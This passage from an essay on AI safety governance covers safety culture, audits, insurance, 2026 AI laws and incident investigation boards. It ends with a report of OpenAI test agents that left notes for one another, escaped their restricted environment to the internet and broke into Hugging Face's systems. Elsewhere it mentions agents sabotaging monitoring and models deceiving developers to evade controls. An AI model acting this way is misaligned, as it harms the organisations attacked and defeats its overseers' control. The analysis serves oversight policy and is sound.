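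Another group of researchers studied what they called high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. According to Kroll and colleagues' summary of this research, these organizations investigate small irregularities instead of tolerating them, value maintenance, and give people overlapping duties so that they check one another's work. They make clear who makes each decision, but on the best teams a junior member can overrule a senior one when necessary for safety.

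Both camps accept that accidents can emerge from complexity, but they disagree on whether added controls reduce the danger or increase the complexity. Kroll and colleagues side with Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who analyzed the Mars Polar Lander. She thinks a control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. A redesign that removes the hazard is best, because it can reduce both danger and complexity.

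Safety records cannot easily settle the dispute. A long run without a catastrophe puts only a loose limit on the rate of very rare ones, as the arithmetic of testing showed, so admirers of high-reliability organizations may be praising luck as well as skill. A safe period doesn't refute Perrow's theory either, because an accident could still follow. The research does support the narrower claim that organizations can become very good at handling trouble that gives frequent warnings, such as those a carrier's crew gets every day.

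People in an organization can also stop heeding warnings. In January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in unusually cold weather. A rubber seal in a booster rocket failed, the shuttle broke apart and all seven crew members died. Engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights, but those shuttles had come home safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a degraded condition as normal because it has had no immediate visible consequences. A few engineers argued against launching below the temperatures for which the rockets were designed, but the launch went ahead because of pressures at NASA and its contractor.

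The same thing could happen at the company in the AI agent example. If it releases the agent and no customer complains, the next tester who sees a deleted file will have a precedent for ignoring it.

The sociologist Susan Silbey distrusts much of the talk about safety culture. In *Talking about safety and culture*, she counts more than 2,250 articles that mentioned it between 2000 and 2007, against 570 in the decade before. In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), she finds three ideas of culture in this literature. Some writers treat it as attitudes that cause safe or unsafe behaviour, and others as something managers can engineer. Silbey prefers the third idea, that culture is the changing product of what people do together and nobody can adjust it at will to prevent accidents. Kroll and colleagues cite her warning that engineers talk about culture as if it were an operating system they could install.

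Silbey also objects that talk of culture hides differences of interest and power. Managers who diagnose a poor culture often try to correct the attitudes of the workers with the least authority, who then bear the responsibility for accidents. The first official explanation of Chernobyl followed this pattern. She wants researchers to study how conflict and rival centres of power, rather than a harmonious culture, might make technology safer. On this view, the tester needs a department powerful enough to challenge the product team, and a workshop on values would do little to help her.

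### Six lessons from past disasters

Kroll and colleagues combine these ideas in a list of six lessons that organizations keep failing to learn. They think each lesson applies to AI.

| Lesson | A past case | How it appears in AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations misjudge risk | NASA and its contractors failed to combine what different teams knew before *Challenger* | Companies treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
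| Incentives favour other goals | Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX | Targets reward releases and growth |
| Constant haste uses up safety margins | The US Navy cut short the overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion*, which was later lost | Companies ship trial versions that others come to depend on |
| Bad news does not travel | Silicon Valley Bank discounted its own warning about interest rates | Managers sideline research on harms |
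| Safe components can form an unsafe system | Reactor parts at Chernobyl interacted dangerously | A certified model stands in for control of the whole system |
| Designers pass responsibility down | Prosecutors charged the safety driver after an Uber test car killed a person in 2018 | Suppliers make the user responsible for catching errors |

The bank shows how an organization can discover a danger and then lose sight of it. Its risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates would threaten its bond holdings. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

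Kroll and colleagues recommend explicitly assigning people to attack safety claims, but they warn that this easily becomes an empty exercise. Experiments on teams have found that an appointed devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues know that the dissent is a formality. To be effective, a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. The organization also has to agree in advance that certain concerns will be decisive. Otherwise it has to argue each case from scratch, usually close to a deadline.

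Proponents of this theory see alignment as work on one component of a system, so they consider good results on alignment tests necessary but not proof that a model is safe in use. They also argue that many alignment techniques are based on confusing a better product with a safer one and leave front-line developers or customers responsible for whatever goes wrong. If a hospital chatbot recommends a dangerous drug, for example, the blame falls on the nurse whose job was to catch the mistake.

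They prefer to analyse the whole system, for instance with Leveson's method STAMP. An analyst first defines the losses to avoid, such as a patient receiving two drugs that are dangerous together. She then draws a diagram of everyone and everything that controls the treatment, from the regulator down to the chatbot, and the feedback each receives. Finally, she searches the diagram for paths to a hazardous state. She might find that the nurse never sees the patient's other prescriptions and so cannot spot a conflict. Showing the nurse those prescriptions would help regardless of how good the chatbot is.

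This analysis works well when the component has limited powers, because the analyst can assume that any of its recommendations may be wrong and design the rest of the system accordingly. But an agent that writes code, sends messages and operates other software could reach a hazardous state in a great many ways. An analyst who assumed the worst of it would have to cut most of its connections, and with them most of its usefulness. To leave the connections in place, she has to examine the agent itself and find some reason to believe that it won't misuse them.

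Kroll and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty by leaving open whether STAMP must change for AI systems, which developers specify through examples instead of written procedures. Their criticism is fair when applied to a company that presents an alignment score as proof of safety, but weaker when applied to alignment research, which tries to supply information that the wider analysis needs.

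### AI companies under competitive pressure

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led a team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. In a longer reply, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, defended its safety record and argued that there was no proven playbook for building such systems, so the company had to learn from experience.

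This was one man's account of an internal dispute, though he was well placed to know. The same month, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees could lose their vested equity if they criticized the company. OpenAI then said it would drop the terms. Such agreements directly undermine a safety culture, because people can lose money for reporting problems.

Leike moved to Anthropic, which had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. This is the kind of advance commitment that Kroll and colleagues recommend. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic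 argued that a developer that stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

The reason is serious, because a pause by one company does little good if its rivals carry on. But the change replaces a rule with a judgement about the company's lead, and managers will have to make that judgement when stopping is most expensive. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work after incidents in the summer of 2026, so a company might stop without a binding pledge, at least after something has visibly gone wrong. Kroll and colleagues expect voluntary commitments to hold where safety serves a company's long-term interests, but think outside forces such as regulation have to bind the company where it doesn't.

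Whistleblower laws protect employees who raise concerns that their managers ignore. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report certain dangers to the authorities or to a responsible person inside the company. This protection covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The European Union scheduled its general whistleblower directive to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026.

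Unless an employee is reporting a breach of the Californian act itself, the act protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. A tester who has seen an agent sabotage its own monitoring might meet that condition, but a colleague who suspects that a model's objective is subtly wrong and cannot point to anything it has done probably would not.

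### Concerns that nobody has

Engineers knew about the problems with the rods at Ignalina and the seals on the shuttle, and the bank's risk department knew about the interest rate risk. In each case, a better safety culture could have prevented harm by getting the concern to someone who would act on it.

Culture can also help people find unknown dangers, because it affects how hard they look. The IAEA wants workers to ask before each task what could go wrong and whether anything is unusual. Kroll and colleagues recommend the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons, so that members can voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. They also favour diverse teams, since people with different experience notice different hazards. For example, most pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin,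 are much less accurate on darker skin. Earlier studies had judged the error acceptable, but the US Food and Drug Administration issued a formal alert in 2021, after work in which Black engineers played a large part.

In a premortem, staff at an AI company could easily write "the model was pursuing something we didn't intend, and our tests missed it". Researchers could check a pulse oximeter by measuring oxygen in the blood directly. To check the model, staff would need an observation that differs depending on whether the model is pursuing the intended objective or the unintended one, and even open, conscientious staff may not know of any. The company could still act on the general worry by restricting the model or delaying its release. But without such an observation, it couldn't tell when the precautions had become unnecessary, and the case for dropping them would grow stronger with every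 week of delay.

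## Audits, certification, insurance and regulation

A company that loses money every week it delays a release is badly placed to judge whether the delay is still necessary. Shneiderman's third layer, independent oversight, gives part of that judgement to outsiders, who gain nothing from an early release.

### Who oversees, and when

In 2016 Shneiderman proposed three kinds of independent oversight for algorithms: review of plans before use, continuous monitoring during use, and analysis of disasters afterwards. His lecture slides *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017) give zoning boards as one model for review and the Federal Reserve as one model for monitoring. A zoning board can reject a house before the builder pours the foundations, when changes are cheap, but it sees only drawings. A bank supervisor can catch problems that develop later if the bank keeps sending figures the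 supervisor can interpret.

The slides also list what overseers need, including independence and the power to subpoena evidence and enforce their recommendations. Shneiderman opposes "hold harmless" contracts, in which a customer agrees not to hold the supplier liable for damage. In the Science Friday interview *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, he said lawyers he knew thought existing liability law was probably good enough, though someone still had to apply it.

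In five later recommendations to industry, Shneiderman names who should do this work. Governments would regulate, and he argues that careful regulation sped up innovation in car safety and fuel efficiency, in response to people who fear that rules stifle it. Accounting firms would review AI projects as they now review company accounts. Insurers would set conditions for cover, much as they have long required buildings to meet fire and structural codes. Civil-society groups would expose harms and press companies to fix them. Professional bodies and research institutes would develop standards, although he reports a worry that industry experts dominate these bodies and may push for weak standards.

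He expects accounting firms to be effective partly because they often work closely with a client's internal audit committee, which makes the client more likely to adopt their advice. That closeness can also compromise an audit. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, and approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

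### Four conditions, two cases

An audit is an examination of a system or company against a stated standard by people who do not answer to those examined. It can prevent harm only if four conditions hold. The auditors must be independent, so that they lose nothing by reporting bad news. They must have access to whatever would reveal a failure, and a standard that defines failure. A bad result must also have a consequence, such as a fine, a lost sale or a ban.

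*Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018, meets these conditions better than most AI audits, though the two researchers had no official powers. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so they assembled their own from 1,270 portraits of members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and labelled each by gender and skin type.

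In 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the audit and added two companies. The figures are the share of faces each product misclassified.

| Company | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 test | Darker-skinned women, 2017 test | Darker-skinned women, 2018 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
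| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

The companies in the first audit improved a great deal, while the two companies added in the second performed about as badly as the others had in the first. This suggests that public exposure made a difference, but five companies are a small sample. The second audit also used the same portraits, so a company could have tuned its product to them. Shneiderman also credits pressure from Buolamwini's group, the Algorithmic Justice League, with influencing large companies' 2020 decisions to stop selling face recognition to the police.

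The audit was mostly independent, although Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time. Access was easy because the audit needed only the software's answers, which anyone could buy. The standard was also clear, since each face had a label that the software's answer either matched or didn't. The consequence was bad publicity.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a much more powerful overseer, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator certifies that its design meets detailed safety rules, and the FAA could have withheld its certificate. But the FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees, who act on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, which a committee of the House of Representatives later obtained, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

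The FAA also lacked information about MCAS, the function that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing first designed it to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. The safety assessment that the FAA had received still gave the lower figure. Boeing assumed that pilots would counter a false activation within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. In 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

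The FAA had a standard and could impose a severe consequence, but it was not independent enough of Boeing and had too little access to the company's information. People at Boeing had the facts that the FAA lacked, so an independent engineer with the right files could have found the danger.

### How an insurer prices a risk

Insurance gives a company a financial reason to be careful before any court or regulator gets involved. Suppose an insurer covers the customer-service chatbots of 10,000 companies. Each year, 20 of the chatbots cause a claim, and the average claim costs $500,000. The claims total $10 million, so the insurer has to charge each company $1,000 a year, plus an amount for expenses and profit. If companies that keep good logs and let staff check refunds have half as many claims, the insurer can charge them about half as much. It can also refuse to insure companies that do neither.

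This works only if the insurer has a record of losses. An insurer that has covered 300 chatbots for a year without a claim faces the same problem as a team with a clean test record. By the 3/n rule, a claim rate as high as 1% a year remains plausible, so the fair price could lie anywhere between almost nothing and $5,000. The record also has to describe the product the insurer covers now, but AI developers replace their models every few months.

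Shared models cause further trouble. An insurer pools many customers because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. If the yearly loss of one customer has standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely it varies) and losses are independent, the average loss over n customers has standard deviation σ/√n. With 10,000 customers, that is a hundredth of σ. But if the losses of any two customers have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

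σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

which never falls below ρσ², however many customers the insurer adds. With a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation stays above a tenth of σ, about ten times what the insurer would expect if losses were independent. Thousands of companies build products on the same few models, so one faulty update could produce claims from many of them at once.

Insurers have responded cautiously. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Other firms are selling insurance for AI risks. In 2025, Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform badly, and the AI Underwriting Company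 combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own standard.

The second approach is closer to what Shneiderman has in mind, because the insurer has to find out what its customer is doing. An exclusion leaves the loss with the customer, who may become more careful or may not notice the clause. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to settle the insurers' requests quickly and to require frontier companies that sell them AI to carry explicit cover for AI risks.

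Even a well-informed insurer bases premiums on past losses or on engineers' estimates from similar systems. A model with a subtly wrong objective would generate no claims until it caused harm, so its developer might pay the lowest premium until then.

### What auditors of frontier models can see

Buolamwini and Gebru needed only outputs for their audit. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and co-authors, 2024) examines how much more an auditor can do with other kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to a model and reads the answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect and alter the weights (the model's parameters) and watch the calculations inside the network. The paper also considers "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

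Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model will explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. With black-box access, she can try many phrasings, but if the model refuses them all, she has learned only how it responds to those phrasings. With access to the weights, she can search much more efficiently by calculating which changes to a request would most raise the probability of a harmful answer. She can also train the model a little further to see whether it still has the knowledge it refuses to share. The training data might show that the developer never removed the relevant papers, and the developer's records might show that an earlier test went badly.

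When Casper and co-authors wrote, auditors typically had only black-box access. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. Developers who grant more access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and they can influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

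Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes independent auditing. He and co-authors from universities, testing organizations and an insurer propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which express how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At Level 2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organization more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

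Brundage and colleagues envisage audits that draw on model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a careless company can still release a product that looks safe. Auditors would also disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a company they audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest creating a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. They warn that findings about a model can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes it, and want each finding to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold.

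Unlike many proposals, this one explicitly covers the problem that concerns alignment researchers, because it includes harm from a system "pursuing the wrong goal" in the scope of an audit, as a form of unintended behaviour. It is uncertain whether the proposed access would be enough to find such a goal. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. That would have been decisive at Boeing, where employees knew things the regulator did not. But an AI company can be honest and still not know its model's objective. Full access would let auditors learn what the company knows, but to learn more they would need a method for inferring objectives from weights, training data or behaviour. Researchers have begun to test such methods, but auditors have no accepted standard for what counts as a good result.

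### The rules in October 2026

Legislators have moved quickly since Brundage and colleagues published their proposal in January. The table gives the position in early October 2026.

| Measure | Status | What outsiders check | A model's objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with compulsory audits from 2028 | Whether the developer meets the act's safety duties and follows its own framework | Only through what the framework promises |
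| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, but audits are voluntary | Controls needed to comply with state law | Only as far as state law requires |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Law, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Compliance with the act, and systemic risks | Indirectly, as a source of loss of control |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Companies' internal controls | Not among the reported commitments |
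| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | Whether catastrophic risk is adequately mitigated | Possibly, depending on the verifier |

Illinois went furthest in making audits compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. They must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. A developer qualifies as large if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) estimates that only a handful of companies meet these thresholds today.

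The act meets most of the four conditions at least partly. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and although the developer pays the auditor, the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is small for companies of this size.

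The weakest condition is the standard, because the developer largely writes it. The act requires a framework to cover certain topics, such as the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, but the developer chooses the thresholds. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, and need not decide whether the model is safe. While the bill was in committee, the industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Both have a point, since a firm may be competent to check whether a company kept its promises but have no agreed way to judge whether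 those promises are good enough.

Under the act, a model evading its developer's control counts as a catastrophic risk if it could lead to enough harm, and the framework must address models that circumvent oversight inside the company. The auditor would therefore look for a procedure for handling such behaviour. If the company had committed in its framework to test for unintended objectives, she would check that it ran the tests. The company could still pass with weak tests if it ran them as promised.

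Two laws that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate AI auditors more than AI companies. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains how they fit together. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law to register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign someone to audit an area of a company that the person was responsible for there in the previous 12 months. SB 813 creates a voluntary designation, "independent verification organization", for organizations that demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks.

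These audits are voluntary, but companies have a legal incentive to undergo them, because a court may treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm from a model. Under an earlier version of SB 813, according to a California State Assembly committee paper, a state commission would have written minimum standards based on existing law and more advanced ones that reflected emerging best practice. Legislators removed the commission on 24 August, and BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the change but still opposed the bill as premature. A separate California law does require operators to have companion chatbots independently audited for child safety, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

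On 18 September Newsom ordered state officials to consider stronger measures, including auditors stationed inside frontier companies and a "kill switch" that the government would verify. Their recommendations are due by 16 November. On-site auditors would improve access more than anything in the two laws, because they could follow a model through training instead of seeing only the finished product.

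The European Union has the strongest powers of inspection. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and developers of such models must evaluate them and reduce the risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through technical means, including its source code. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

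The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025 to help developers comply, comes closest to naming a model's objectives. It treats loss of control as a systemic risk that developers must assess, and lists misalignment with human intent among the tendencies that could lead to it. A developer that follows the code therefore has to consider whether its model is pursuing something unintended, though the code provides no test that would settle this. A Commission expert could ask for the developer's evidence.

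The US federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord, which CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes as a voluntary agreement to "self-police" AI development. According to press reports, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, so oversight would be somewhat independent, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. In 2020 Shneiderman criticized the White House for publishing ten principles on AI and then retreating to voluntary industry standards.

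The FRONTIER Act would turn some of these promises into legal duties. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, drawing on a larger draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would require developers of frontier models to publish plans for managing severe risks and submit to independent verification organizations. Obernolte hopes for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so the Illinois audits might never begin in their present form.

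The bill sets a single standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and lets licensed verifiers compete over how to assess it. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model, argues that a law with fixed testing methods would soon be out of date. It also argues that verifiers will stay honest because the government can revoke their licences if their work fails in practice. But Fathom wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

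Competition could also make verifiers less thorough, since a company may prefer the one that finds the fewest problems. The threat of losing a licence counters this if poor work is discovered soon enough, as it would be if a verifier approved a model that members of the public could easily misuse. Representative Sam Liccardo, who wants Congress to pass the bill, told Saxena that his priorities include AI systems that pursue objectives their operators did not intend. A verifier that missed such an objective might keep its licence for years and meanwhile could undercut a rival that spent money looking for one.

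## Incident reporting and investigation boards

Auditors usually arrive before anything has gone wrong and have to decide where to look, while accident investigators start from a crash or a near miss and work back to the cause. Shneiderman wants a board of such investigators for algorithms. Members of both parties in Congress proposed versions of such a board in 2026, after AI agents had broken into the systems of real organizations.

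### One faulty valve

The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB's) work on the Boeing 737 rudder is a good example of the method and of how long it can take.

On 3 March 1991 a United Airlines 737 rolled over and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. US rules require the airline to notify the board of a crash at once and preserve the wreckage and records. But the flight recorder had stored only five measurements, which did not include the rudder's position. After 21 months the board reported that it could not determine the cause.

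In September 1994 a USAir 737 crashed in much the same way near Pittsburgh, killing 132 people. Its recorder had not stored the rudder's position either. In June 1996 an Eastwind Airlines 737 rolled sharply on its way into Richmond, Virginia, but the pilots regained control and landed. This gave investigators an intact aircraft and a crew who could describe what it had done. In a laboratory test they pumped hot hydraulic fluid into a very cold rudder valve, and it jammed. Further analysis showed that after such a jam the rudder could move in the opposite direction to the pilot's command.

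The board published its conclusions in 1999. It does not decide who is to blame, and US law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so manufacturers and airlines have less reason to hide what they know. Their engineers help with the investigation because they know the aircraft best, but the board writes the findings. The board cannot order anyone to act on its findings, but the FAA can, and in 2002 it ordered a redesigned rudder system for all US 737s. The FAA had already required airliners to record more measurements so that later investigators would have better evidence.

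In all, 157 people died before anyone understood the valve. The finding was still very useful, because thousands of aircraft had the same valve and mechanics could replace it in every one.

### Flights that landed safely

The Eastwind flight was a near miss, and near misses let people learn about a danger without the losses of a crash, if someone reports them. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

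The FAA responded with a reporting programme, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names, alerts whoever can fix an urgent hazard, and publishes the reports in a searchable database. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are not protected. NASA has received about two million reports.

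Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a hazard is a poor guide to how often it occurs. Somebody also has to act on the information. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB went through existing records and found that helicopters and aeroplanes had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in a little over three years.

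Even so, flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed, per boarding worldwide, fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Some of the improvements came from investigations. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required large airliners to carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Engines, radar and training also improved over the same decades, so investigations don't account for the whole decline in risk.

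### From an algorithms board to reporting laws

In a 2017 lecture at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. The United States has not created one, but parts of the idea have spread.

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects reports of harm and near harm from AI so that developers can learn from one another's failures. It holds more than a thousand incidents. Most entries rely on news stories, so the database mostly covers failures that someone noticed and a journalist chose to report. Its editors have no power to demand logs.

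Other proposals came closer to NASA's system. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2024) announced a bipartisan bill for a voluntary database of AI security incidents, including near misses. The Federation of American Scientists suggested a broader voluntary hub, partly modelled on aviation's reporting system, where companies could report AI failures and other hazardous incidents to a federal agency.

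Some reporting is now compulsory. California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. New York's limit, from January 2027, is 72 hours. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. All these periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so the deadlines don't apply to incidents it fails to detect.

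California also defines an incident narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Congress is considering several reporting bills. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days after discovering dangerous activity to report it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The FRONTIER Act includes a confidential channel open to developers and the public, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. As introduced, it would also override state reporting duties. In November, one of its sponsors summarized a revision that would let stricter state laws stand,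 but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the revised text has not appeared.

The same article describes an odd gap in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require incident reports within 15 days. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, in an incident that began in a test and mainly involved an unreleased model.

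### Two bills for an investigation board

The US government has already tried the NTSB model for computer security. PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* covers President Biden's order for review boards, which led to the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was part of the Department of Homeland Security and had no subpoena power. The department dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks.

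Two bills from the autumn of 2026 would create a successor that also covers AI. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the board's powers, and ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* covers its reporting system. On 18 November Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would put a board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the department that dismissed the earlier board. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* outline the bill.

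| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena power | Yes | None reported |
| Independence | Separate body with five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms; at most three from one party | Board inside CISA, with rules on conflicts of interest and regular oversight by Congress |
| Near misses | The board investigates them and receives voluntary, anonymized reports | No provision reported |
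| Enforcement | No regulatory power; no finding of fault or liability | No regulatory or enforcement power; no finding of civil or criminal liability |

Markey's version is much closer to the NTSB, whose members serve under the same rules. Subpoena power is probably the most important difference. AI companies now largely investigate themselves. Some admit outside researchers, but Johnson notes that the companies set the scope, terms and timing. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that critics want an outside board because the companies have a conflict of interest.

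Neither board could make a company change anything. The NTSB can't either, but it sends its recommendations to an agency that can ground an aircraft. No federal agency has comparable authority over AI models. Both boards would deal with cyber incidents, so neither would have an obvious reason to investigate if an agent gave thousands of people subtly harmful medical advice without breaking into anything.

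Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, so Markey's side will be stronger in the next Congress. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies over the hacks and push for new rules, while Republicans complain that federal agencies are not enforcing existing laws.

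### How OpenAI found its own agents

Developers use Hugging Face's platform to share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data.

The intruders were OpenAI's agents. The company had been testing them on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

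In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, OpenAI traces the behaviour to May. Agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another on an internal service meant to supply software, and some had used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw examples of both around 26 May.

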